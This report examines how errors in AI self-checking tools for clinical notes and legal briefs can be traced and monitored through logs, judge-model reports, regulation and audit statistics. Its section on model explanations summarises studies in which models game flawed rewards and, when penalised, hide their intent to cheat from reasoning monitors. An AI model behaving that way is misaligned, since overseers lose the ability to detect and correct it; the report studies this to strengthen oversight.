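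Disciplining a judge is harder. Anyone can complain about a US federal judge to the chief judge of the regional appeals court, and a council of judges can reprimand her or temporarily stop assigning her new cases. But the complaint must concern her conduct, such as signing orders she hadn't read, rather than whether her decision was right. Only Congress can remove her, by impeachment. In England, judges are personally responsible under official guidance for whatever they issue in their own name, and a separate office investigates complaints about their conduct. Judges in both countries are generally immune from claims for damages over their decisions, so someone harmed by a judgment that cites an invented precedent can have it corrected but can't expect compensation from the judge.

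### Compared with medicine

A lawyer who signs a brief has a stricter duty than a doctor who signs a note. A doctor can argue that competent colleagues rely on automated checks, but a lawyer must have read the cases she cites. This difference is mostly fair, because the lawyer can always look up the opinion. An opponent and a judge may also read the brief after her, while often nobody reads a doctor's note until the patient is ill again. Even so, the opponents in *Noland* and the dog case missed the errors. A harmed patient, however, has better prospects against the vendor than a harmed client does, because bodily injury supports claims that financial loss usually doesn't.

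## What records are needed to trace an error?

To trace an error that passed a model's check, an investigator needs a log of how the document was processed, plus records of how the check was designed and the model was trained. The log shows where the error got through, but usually not why the model wasn't checking for it. That depends on the rubric used for the check and on what the model was rewarded for in training. European law will require logs from some clinical and judicial tools, though not before December 2027. Hardly any rules require developers to tell hospitals or patients what a model was rewarded for.

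### Working back from the chest-pain note

After the patient's heart attack, the hospital asks an investigator to find out why his note lacks the emergency instruction. She starts with the signed note and works back towards the conversation. The table lists her questions, the record she uses to answer each one, and an invented log entry for this note.

| Question | Record | Entry for this note |
|---|---|---|
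| Who reviewed the note? | Access log | Dr A opened it at 14:41:10 and signed at 14:41:52, with no edits. She did not open the transcript. |
| What did she see? | Display record | A green tick labelled "Complete" |
| What did the check return? | Full verdict and critique | Pass on 14 of 14 criteria. "No omissions found." |
| Which check ran? | Version record | The scribe's own model (release of 14 August) in a fresh call, with check prompt 12 and rubric 9 |
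| What did the check receive? | Complete prompt | The draft, the rubric and the full transcript |
| What did the scribe write? | Every draft | One draft, without the emergency instruction |
| What did the scribe receive? | Recording, transcript and prompt | The full transcript, with the instruction to call an ambulance at minute 14 |
| Who chose the criteria? | Approval record | The vendor's clinical lead approved rubric 9 on 3 March. The hospital's medical director accepted it on 20 April. |

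These entries point to two faults. The scribe left out a sentence it had received, and the check had no criterion that covered it. If the transcript had lacked the sentence, the fault would have been in the speech-recognition software, and a check that read only the transcript could not have detected the loss. If an earlier draft had contained the sentence, the fault would have been in a later edit that removed it.

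The 42 seconds look bad for the doctor, but the investigator should see her clinic schedule before drawing conclusions.

The version record should identify the underlying model as well as the product because, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, a vendor that updates the model has created a new judge even if the product keeps its name. The log should also hold a fingerprint of each stored text, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. If the hospital keeps its own copy of the fingerprints, the vendor can't quietly edit a draft after a complaint.

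The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* adds records from earlier in the model's development, including an identifier for each dataset and each training run. With these records, the investigator could connect the August release to the training run that produced it.

Software can't fill in the last row by itself, so someone has to record who approved the rubric and what it was for. If a clinician wrote the rubric to check drug names and an engineer later reused it to check completeness, the recorded purpose would reveal the mismatch.

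### What a legal brief needs as well

For the late-claim brief, the most useful extra record is the text of the court's opinion as the checking model received it. If the model received only the case name and the lawyer's sentence, it relied on its training, and the fix is to supply the opinion. If it received the whole opinion and still confirmed the citation, it misread the case, and more text won't help.

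The log should also pair each legal claim with the passage that is supposed to support it, and record who opened the opinion and when. If a relevant authority is missing, there is no citation to check, so the firm would have to keep a record of the searches it ran, with the database and date for each. A later reader could then tell whether the searches missed a contrary decision or someone saw it and left it out.

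A log like this would have settled whether the extra AI tools in *Noland* added false quotations or only missed them.

### The report on the judge model

A log entry shows that the note passed rubric 9. The investigator also needs the developer's tests of rubric 9 to learn whether anyone had reason to trust it. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a standard report for such tests, and consider it complete if an independent reader could reconstruct the evaluation from it.

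The team locks the judge's configuration before testing it, and the report begins by listing every part that could change a verdict: the model version, full prompts, rubric, example answers, tools, settings and the rule for combining scores. If the team uses several judges, the report also gives each one's model family and how often the judges make the same mistakes.

It also lists the criteria that the team considered and dropped. Rubrics can narrow while people write them, because teams tend to keep the items they can label reliably. Suppose an early version included "follow-up instructions are complete", and the team dropped it because the clinicians kept disagreeing about it. The list would record who made that decision and why, so a reader could tell that the omission was deliberate.

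For comparison with the judge, several clinicians apply the same rubric to the same cases without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. The report keeps their original ratings and separates mistakes from reasonable differences in judgment. If two clinicians disagree about whether a note contains the emergency instruction, one has made a mistake and the team should resolve it. They can reasonably differ on whether a note is complete enough, so the report should show where the judge's rating falls within their range.

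Whose judgment the team uses can matter a lot. In one audit the paper cites, three urologists applied the same guidelines to transcripts of 124 consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. The auditor's accuracy therefore depended on which urologist supplied the reference answers.

For each yes-or-no criterion, the report gives a two-by-two table that counts how many unsafe and safe notes the judge flagged or passed. In the paper's constructed example, the judge passes five unsafe notes and flags five safe ones in each of two sets of 100 notes.

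| | Unsafe notes common | Unsafe notes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, flagged | 45 | 0 |
| Unsafe, passed | 5 | 5 |
| Safe, flagged | 5 | 5 |
| Safe, passed | 45 | 90 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% agreement in both cases. In the second, the check caught nothing.

If the judge's verdicts are also used to train a model, the report needs to give the source of every label, the raters' qualifications and how often the raters agreed. A fixed set of model-written labels can at least be audited, though its systematic errors may be hard to spot.

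Abou Mrad and colleagues say their proposed requirements still need testing, and one of the researchers co-founded a company that develops infrastructure for accountable clinical AI. Current practice falls far short of these requirements. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 36 of 49 healthcare studies using judge models reported no bias testing, and only one examined demographic fairness.

### Documenting the reward

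If training taught the scribe to leave out follow-up advice, neither the log nor the judge report will necessarily show it. The investigator needs a record of the reward, including who wrote the rubric, whose preferences the developer used, whether a model from the same family supplied any labels, and which failures the developer already knew about. For the chest-pain scribe, an invented record might read:

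- Rubric: two physicians wrote 30 criteria, and a language model expanded them to 400. No physician read the expanded set.
- Preferences: clinicians made 4,000 comparisons between notes without access to the transcripts. An earlier version of the scribe's own model made another 60,000.
- Known failures: shorter notes tend to win. Notes without follow-up instructions rose from 4% to 6% after training.

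An investigator would learn from this record that the labellers couldn't have noticed a missing instruction, and that the developer knew omissions had increased. The record wouldn't be enough to prove that training caused this particular omission.

One precedent is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short document that accompanies a model and covers its intended use, its training and test data, and its performance for different groups of people. The format spread widely, and the FDA included an example in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (Mondaq, *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*). But a model card mostly describes a finished model and has no standard place to record the reward.

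Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues tried to fill that gap with *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A Reward Report sets out what the designers chose to optimise and why, who has a say in that choice, and how they will notice if it goes wrong. The designers update it as the system changes, so it is also a history of their decisions. A developer who replaced one rubric with another would have to add an entry explaining the change.

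The system cards that large developers publish with new models in 2026 are much longer than the original model cards. They report tests for dangerous capabilities, and sometimes for reward hacking, but tend to describe the reward only in general terms, such as a mixture of human and AI feedback. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish the principles they want their models to follow. A hospital can therefore find out roughly what the developer was aiming for, but generally not who judged the clinical answers or whether another copy of the model did.

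### Can the model's explanation serve as evidence?

The critique stored with the chest-pain note reads "No omissions found". This is good evidence of what the software produced and, if the doctor opened it, of what she was shown, but it is poor evidence of why the check passed the note.

Several experiments have shown that models' explanations can omit what influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

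The chain of reasoning that newer models write before they answer can leave out what influenced the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw. It learned to do this almost every time, but in most of the tasks its reasoning mentioned the flaw in under 2% of cases. An investigator who searched that model's reasoning for signs of a faulty reward would probably have found none.

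Written reasoning can still be useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model caught more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the first model's actions. But when they penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. If a developer rewards reassuring critiques, those critiques could become unreliable as evidence in the same way.

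These models are old now, but the reasoning of newer ones isn't necessarily easier to follow. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that an observer is less able to tell from the model's reasoning what it is doing. A hospital therefore can't assume that upgrading the model behind its scribe will give it a better record for tracing errors.

Asking the model afterwards why it passed the note is even less useful. Unless the original records are in its prompt, it has no record of the check to draw on, but it will produce a plausible answer anyway. Schwartz got that kind of answer when he asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real.

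It is better to treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it. The investigator could run the locked check 20 times on the original note and 20 times on a copy with the emergency instruction restored. If the check passes both versions nearly every time, it doesn't respond to the instruction, regardless of the explanation in the critique. She could add a follow-up item to the rubric and run both sets again. If the check now fails the original note, the missing item explains the pass. If it still passes the note, the model can't find the omission even when prompted to look for it, and a longer rubric won't be enough.

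This test requires the exact model version, which the developer may have retired by the time anyone complains. A vendor could ask for continued access in its contract. Without that access, the investigator has only the stored outputs. Some developers give customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, which should be labeled as a summary in the log.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and supervise it in use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended this year.

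Article 12 lists what each log entry must contain only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a result. No such rule covers a doctor who signs a note, and nothing explicitly requires the log to include a self-check's verdict or rubric version. The better reading is that the verdict must be logged, because nobody can monitor a safety check without knowing what it decided. A vendor could still argue that recording only times and errors is enough, and no court has ruled on this.

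The Act also requires the vendor to document what the system is designed to optimise for and, where relevant, how it labelled the training data. The vendor's quality-management documents must set out the responsibilities of managers and staff, which should help to identify who approved a rubric. A vendor that builds on another company's model needs a written agreement covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. These requirements are the closest the Act comes to reward documentation, but regulators might accept "accurate and complete notes" as a description of what a scribe optimises for. The documents also go to regulators, not to patients.

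These duties cover only some of the tools used in medicine and law. A medical device that contains AI is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Software that proposes a diagnosis will often qualify, while a scribe that only drafts notes may not be a medical device. In law, the Act covers tools that judges use, or that others use on their behalf, to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. It also covers similar tools for alternative dispute resolution. It doesn't list an ordinary law firm's drafting tool, so the duties wouldn't apply to the late-claim brief even if they applied to the judge's own research tool.

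None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus is in force. The date for judicial tools moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay partly to technical standards and national oversight arrangements that weren't ready.

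The European Commission may also narrow the duties for medical devices before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there. It can limit Articles 12 and 19, which cover a vendor's logging and log retention, but not Article 26, which requires a hospital to keep the logs it controls. A hospital could therefore have to keep logs that the vendor no longer has to generate in the same form.

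### Six months of logs, ten years of claims

Articles 19 and 26 require vendors and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 18 requires vendors to keep their technical and quality documents for ten years after the product goes on the market.

Under the EU's new product liability directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. American malpractice deadlines are often two or three years, and many states allow more time for injuries that a patient couldn't have discovered earlier.

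Suppose the chest-pain patient requests his records eight months after the visit. If the hospital kept its logs only for the minimum period, it has already deleted the verdict. The vendor still has rubric 9 and its successor, rubric 10, which added a check for follow-up instructions. But nobody can show which one was used to check his note, because the verdict was the only record linking a rubric to him.

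Six months is the minimum, and a regulator could well decide it is too short for a product whose errors may not be found for years. The simplest rule for a hospital is to keep the log for as long as it keeps the note.

### American transparency rules

American rules focus more on describing a product than on logging each use. The main rule for health software is the Department of Health and Human Services' HTI-1, whose requirements for decision support took effect in January 2025. Under it, developers of certified electronic record systems must let users see 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply as part of the system, including its purpose, training data, known limits, test results and update schedule.

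HTI-1 doesn't require a log for each note or an account of the reward, and it doesn't cover a scribe that a hospital buys separately from its record system. In December 2025 the department proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove HTI-1's "model card" requirements. A hospital that wants this information would do better to require it in its contracts than to rely on HTI-1.

Device makers often build on a model whose training and limits they can't inspect. The FDA is considering a proposal under which the model's developer could voluntarily give it a confidential master file. A device maker could then refer to the file, with permission, when seeking approval for its own product. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file might cover the model's architecture, where its training data came from, its failure modes,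 commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available.

The FDA would not be approving the model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the device maker would still have to show that its finished product is safe and effective, and warns that formal policy may take months or years. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is only a discussion paper, with comments due by 19 October 2026, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

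A master file would give the chest-pain investigator little direct help. It would go to the FDA, not to her hospital, and its suggested contents don't specifically include whose preferences shaped the reward. Many scribes may also fall outside the FDA's authority, and developers may choose not to submit a file. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA acknowledges developers' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

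### Privacy, privilege, secrecy and cost

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping all this. A recording of a medical visit is highly sensitive, and European data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. A hospital can reduce the risk by storing the transcript under the same access controls as the rest of the medical record, deleting the audio once someone has verified the transcript, and suspending deletion when a patient complains. It can keep versions, verdicts and times for longer because they reveal much less. But if it deletes the transcript too, the omission becomes nearly impossible to prove, since a fingerprint can only verify a copy that still exists. Patients could reasonably have a say in whether the hospital deletes the transcript.

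Lawyers have a different worry, which is that a log of prompts may show the other side what a lawyer thought was weak in her client's case. Legal privilege and the American protection for lawyers' preparatory work will often cover such material, though a firm shouldn't assume that they cover everything it types into an outside company's product. The firm can store prompts separately from a record of which authorities someone opened and when. If a court asks how a false citation got into a brief, that record may be enough to answer. Privilege belongs to the client, so it generally won't let a lawyer withhold the log from a client who is suing her over the brief.

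A hospital needs to know the 14 criteria behind a green tick before it can decide what its doctors must check themselves. Developers will object that rubrics and reward data are trade secrets. That objection has some merit for a full training set, but much less for these criteria. Developers can show the rest to a regulator without revealing it to competitors. In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the master file to an arrangement for drugs: the maker of a gel capsule can keep its recipe private while the FDA sees what it needs to assess a drug that uses the capsule.

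Storing these records is cheap. If each visit produces 100 kilobytes of text, including the transcript, prompts, drafts and verdict, a vendor handling a million visits a week would add about 5.2 terabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping each year's text would cost roughly $100 a month. Audio at five megabytes a visit would cost about $5,200 a month for each year of recordings. Clinicians' time is the main expense. Labelling one set of hospital summaries took more than 1,600 hours, and a new version of the judge may need a new comparison with clinicians' labels. A small clinic can't pay for that, so the vendor should do it once for each version and share the results with every customer. Each clinic would then only need to check a small sample of its own notes.

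## How should a self-evaluating system be monitored in use?

A system that checks its own work can't flag errors that its own checks miss. Doctors or lawyers need to read a random sample of the outputs it passed, without seeing its verdicts, and someone needs the authority to withdraw the system if these reviewers find too many errors. Between audits, software can help by detecting changes. In medicine, the FDA has started to consider this kind of monitoring. Nobody regulates legal drafting software in the same way, so law firms and courts would have to organise the monitoring themselves.

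In the earlier example, a change to the AI scribe's reward signal raised the share of notes without follow-up instructions from 4% to 6%. The extra faulty notes pass the check along with the rest, so the vendor's weekly pass rate doesn't change. Although the logs cover all of these notes, nobody has a reason to open the logs.

### A monitoring procedure

Abou Mrad and colleagues describe most of the parts of a monitoring programme for clinical judge models. A hospital that used the scribe could put them in this order:

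1. Before launch, the hospital writes down the fault rate it will accept and what it will do if an audit finds a higher one.
2. Each month, software draws one random sample of passed notes and another of flagged notes. Clinicians compare each note with the recording, without knowing the verdict.
3. Clinicians also review a separate sample from high-risk visits, such as those for chest pain.
4. The current judge model re-scores a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled.
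5. If any result crosses its threshold, or someone reports serious harm, a named person investigates the scribe, the judge, the rubric and the mix of patients.
6. If clinical performance has fallen below the agreed limit, the hospital returns to the previous version, even if the judge's scores have improved.

A hospital that chooses its threshold after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one it has already met. Reviewing a sample of flagged notes matters because a check that blocks or rewrites drafts can also do harm by rejecting good ones. The judge and a clinician may both miss the same thing, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend randomly reviewing notes on which the two agree, in addition to reviewing those on which they disagree.

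Auditors should report the fault rate for the high-risk sample separately from the rate for the random sample. If they find three faults in 300 random notes (1%) and ten in 100 chest-pain notes (10%), the combined rate is 3.25%, which describes neither the hospital's notes as a whole nor its chest-pain visits.

If an auditor finds a note without an emergency instruction, the hospital should correct it and contact the patient that day, without waiting for the monthly figures.

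### What 300 clean notes show

If auditors read 300 randomly chosen passed notes and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be almost 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 notes without a fault is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and at higher rates the chance is smaller. Statisticians would therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound. When auditors find no faults, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of notes. One fault in the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

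This assumes that auditors catch every fault in the notes they review. If they catch only one fault in three, like the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages, then finding no faults in a sample of 300 puts the upper bound on the fault rate near 3%. Auditors who have the recording and enough time should do much better, and a hospital can measure how much better by slipping a few notes with known faults into each audit.

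### Can the hospital use the flags instead?

It is tempting to skip the audit and estimate the fault rate from the share of notes that the check flags. If p is the true share of faulty notes and q is the share flagged, then

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

The first term counts the faulty notes that the check catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for p gives

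p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works well if the test is good, but poorly for the weak check in the earlier example of 1,000 notes, which had 10% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The denominator is then 0.05, so the formula multiplies any error in q by 20. The estimated fault rate is 2% if the check flags 5.1% of notes and 12% if it flags 5.6%.

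A vendor with millions of notes could measure the flag rate q very precisely, but it would also need to know the specificity. If the true specificity were 94.9% instead of the assumed 95%, a flag rate of 5.1% would imply no faulty notes at all. Clinicians would have to label roughly 180,000 sound notes to measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point. Having them audit a few hundred passed notes directly would be far cheaper.

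### Detecting a slow change

Small monthly audits can also miss a modest rise in faults, because each month's increase can look like chance. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can reveal the rise by adding up these small excesses. Hospitals have used such charts to monitor surgeons, adjusting for how ill each patient was. Researchers have also applied a related test retrospectively to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using these methods to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge on audited cases.

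Suppose clinicians audit 100 passed notes a week and normally find two faulty ones. The hospital wants to know if that number doubles to four, so it sets an allowance halfway between, at three. Each week it updates a running total:

new total = old total + faults found − 3, or zero if the result is negative.

It investigates when the total reaches 6.

| Week | Faulty notes found | Running total |
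|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 (investigate) |

No single week looks alarming. If faults occur independently, a chart with these settings gives a false alarm about once in 400 weeks and takes about six weeks on average to detect a doubling in the fault rate. A simpler rule that called for an investigation after any week with seven or more faults would give a false alarm about once in 220 weeks and take about nine weeks to detect the same change.

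### Did the scribe change, or did the judge?

When scores fall, the scribe may have got worse or the judge may have got stricter. The hospital can often tell which by checking whether the judge's scores have also fallen on the fixed set of labelled notes, and whether the clinicians' audit shows that new notes have got worse.

| Judge's scores on the fixed set | Clinicians' audit of new notes | Likely explanation |
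|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same fault rate | The judge changed |
| Steady | More faults | The scribe or the mix of patients changed |
| Changed | More faults | The judge changed, and so did the scribe or the patients |
| Steady | Same fault rate, but the judge flags more notes | The judge is reacting to a new kind of note |

In the second case, the hospital can run the previous version of the scribe on recent recordings and have clinicians look for faults in both versions' notes, without knowing which version wrote which. If they find just as many faults in both, the patients or the record templates have probably changed.

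*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) automates part of this comparison. A cheap judge scores every output, a stronger and more expensive one scores a sample, and the software raises an alarm if quality seems to fall. The stronger judge also regularly re-scores a fixed set of items that people have labelled. Because the items and labels never change, a systematic shift in the usual gap between its scores and the labels can only come from a change in the stronger judge. If the gap shifts before the quality alarm or soon after it, the software attributes the alarm to the stronger judge.

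The method treats its evidence as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and, for each re-scored item, bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 100 is at most 1 in 100. In the main experiment the software ran ten such series, one for each direction of change on five criteria, so the chance of any false alarm was at most 10%, however long it ran. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new item gives no such protection. The repeated test that Li describes as standard industry practice gave false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

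Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers by replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 labelled items and one re-scored after every five outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 outputs. With 50 items, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in four of 60 runs. Li also tested a much harsher judge with the smaller set. In 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system. A hospital that uses too few labelled notes could therefore withdraw a scribe that was working properly.

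The method measures change from a starting point, so it can't detect a weakness the judge has had from the start, such as always missing follow-up instructions. When both the system and the judge change, the method by design attributes the change to the judge, so the team still has to check the system. Li's paper is a single-author preprint with no clinical data.

The judge may also get no better when a vendor upgrades it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judge models on answers that people had already rated. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before it on any dataset. The newest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one dataset when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Asking the same model several times didn't help much, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. With the smallest model,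 taking the majority verdict from five runs raised accuracy from 46.3% to only 48.2%.

The code that reads the judge's verdicts can cause a sudden jump in flags even when neither the scribe nor the judge has changed, so a hospital that sees one should check that code too. In an experiment in which two judges debated, Yang and colleagues' software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict. The researchers hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the large improvement after debate came from the debate itself. This study is also a preprint without clinical data.

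### Monitoring a capability across several tools

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the kinds of task that a hospital's tools share, such as summarising, translating or answering questions, instead of monitoring each tool separately. In its example, a hospital uses one model in three tools, which summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and it can fix all three tools by shortening the input.

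As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the three tools normally produces two omissions per audit, and this month each produces five. Chance alone would produce five or more omissions from a single tool about one time in 19, but 15 or more from all three combined only about one time in 700.

Combining results can also hide a problem. In Li's experiments, the monitor could not detect a decline confined to one topic when it averaged over all topics, but could when it tracked each topic separately. A hospital should therefore check each tool's figures as well as the combined ones. More comparisons will mean more false alarms unless the hospital raises its thresholds.

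Kellogg and colleagues suggest having judge models screen outputs often and people review the flagged cases. This would miss the chest-pain note, since nothing flagged it, so people would also need to review a random sample of unflagged outputs. Kellogg and colleagues do say that judge models need validation and continuing oversight, and that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. They illustrate their proposal with a hypothetical example and haven't tested it in a hospital.

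### Testing a change that the judge chose

When a team uses a judge to choose between versions of a scribe, the judge's scores are no longer good evidence that the chosen version is better, partly because the top score may be due to luck. If a team tests 20 prompts on 100 different notes each, and every prompt produces sound notes 90% of the time, the best will typically score about 95%. The more serious problem is that the judge gives higher scores to prompts whose errors it can't detect, and a larger test doesn't fix that.

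Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore propose comparing the new version with the one it would replace, on cases that nobody used during development. The assessors should not have helped build the judge or choose the version, and they shouldn't know which version wrote which note. The team sets its criteria for success in advance and looks separately for harms and for failures in particular groups of patients. If the team revises the scribe in response to the results, those cases are no longer independent, and it needs new ones for the next decision.

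A small, low-risk change might need only this comparison and a gradual release. For changes that are risky, widespread and hard to reverse, Abou Mrad and colleagues want a prospective study in the clinic. To test a vendor's claim that a judge's labels can replace clinicians' labels in training, they propose training two models that differ only in which labels they use. They found no prospective study that had compared such models using clinical measures independent of the judge.

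These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them is still early. Of the paper's 66 references, 19 are preprints, and two others describe one vendor's own practice. The researchers acknowledge that several claims rest mainly on preprints, including those about reward hacking with medical rubrics and about errors shared by judges from different families. The preprints they cite on separating changes in a judge from changes in a system include the papers by Li and by Yang and colleagues. The case for an independent test depends little on the size of these effects, because without such a test nobody would know their size in a particular product.

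### What the FDA expects of device makers

The FDA already has a procedure for planned changes to AI devices. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The first plans appeared in 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them.

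Abou Mrad and colleagues report that under the FDA's guidance on these plans, manufacturers should justify the reference standard they test against and keep test data separate from development, but that the guidance sets no thresholds for judge models. They propose that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation in the plan when a judge model has selected an update. This would help only with products the FDA regulates as devices.

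The agency's August 2026 discussion paper goes further, suggesting that the experts who grade a device's outputs should be independent of both its manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. The paper, which is quoted at length by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, adds that this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Under that standard, neither a scribe's own model nor another model from the same developer could grade the scribe's outputs.

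That passage concerns testing before sale. For monitoring afterwards, the paper suggests repeating the original benchmark tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. It also raises the question of whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. If the FDA allows this, any independence requirement for judges used before sale should also apply to those used afterwards.

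The paper also raises the question of how manufacturers should handle updates by an outside model developer, who may change the model without telling them. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A manufacturer could require notice of every update and the right to stay on a fixed version while it tests the new one. As a backstop, it could rerun a fixed set of cases every night, an idea that Innolitics put to the FDA in 2024. This would catch a sudden change in how the model handles those cases, but not a fault that the set doesn't cover.

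### More monitoring for less evidence before sale

The most contentious question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring (quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Innolitics strongly favours the trade, arguing that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. It has lobbied for the change since 2024 and openly says it would save manufacturers money.

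Innolitics is right that no study before sale can test every future version. But patients bear the risk until monitoring detects a problem. Suppose a vendor launches a scribe that produces a million notes a week, and 2% of them have a fault nobody has detected. About 80,000 faulty notes will enter patients' records before a monthly audit reports anything. If the vendor limits the first month to 10,000 notes, about 200 will. Relying on monitoring after sale is much easier to defend for a product that starts small, and hard to defend if the product's own check is the only monitoring.

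The FDA is already trying something similar. According to MedTech Dive, its TEMPO pilot exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use, and it includes some devices based on generative AI.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, whose advice differed widely, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful products and discourage investment, and asks the FDA to give weight to clinicians' oversight and to what is practical in a clinic. In reply to an earlier FDA request, the American Hospital Association asked the agency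 to concentrate on higher-risk devices and address the resource barriers to monitoring, 24x7 Magazine reports.

### What could a law firm or a court audit?

Bar associations and courts regulate lawyers, but no agency reviews legal drafting software before sale or monitors it afterwards. A firm can still run much the same audit as a hospital. Each month it could draw a random sample of citations that its software confirmed and give them to a lawyer who didn't work on the cases. Without seeing the software's results, she would read each cited opinion and decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

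The sample should come from many briefs, because a careless lawyer or a badly written prompt may cause several citation errors in one brief. Checking 30 citations from each of ten briefs therefore gives the firm less information than checking one citation from each of 300 briefs. If the correlation between errors in the same brief were 0.1, the 300 citations from ten briefs would give about as much information as 77 independent ones. If the auditor found no errors in them, the upper bound on the error rate would be near 4%, compared with 1% for 300 independent citations.

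To look for missing contrary authority, the auditor has to research a few of the arguments herself before she reads the brief. This is slow, so a firm might reserve it for cases with the most at stake. Most filed briefs are public, so auditing them raises fewer confidentiality problems than auditing prompts. If she finds that the firm has misstated the law to an American court, the lawyer responsible generally has to correct it. The potential embarrassment may discourage firms from doing an audit, although it is better to find the error before the other side does.

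A firm can also keep a set of sentences and cases with known answers, including some sentences that misdescribe a holding, and rerun it whenever the vendor changes the product. A lawyer has to keep the set up to date because, unlike the facts of an old patient visit, the right answers can change when a higher court overrules a case.

Courts could look up every citation in their draft orders in a database and have a clerk from another judge's office read a sample of the cited cases. If a court uses software to summarise the parties' arguments, a clerk could list the issues in a few cases from the briefs alone, then check whether the summary left any out. Doing this before issuing orders could spare the parties an appeal. A sole practitioner who files ten briefs a year could swap briefs with a colleague and check them all instead of sampling.

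### Reporting incidents

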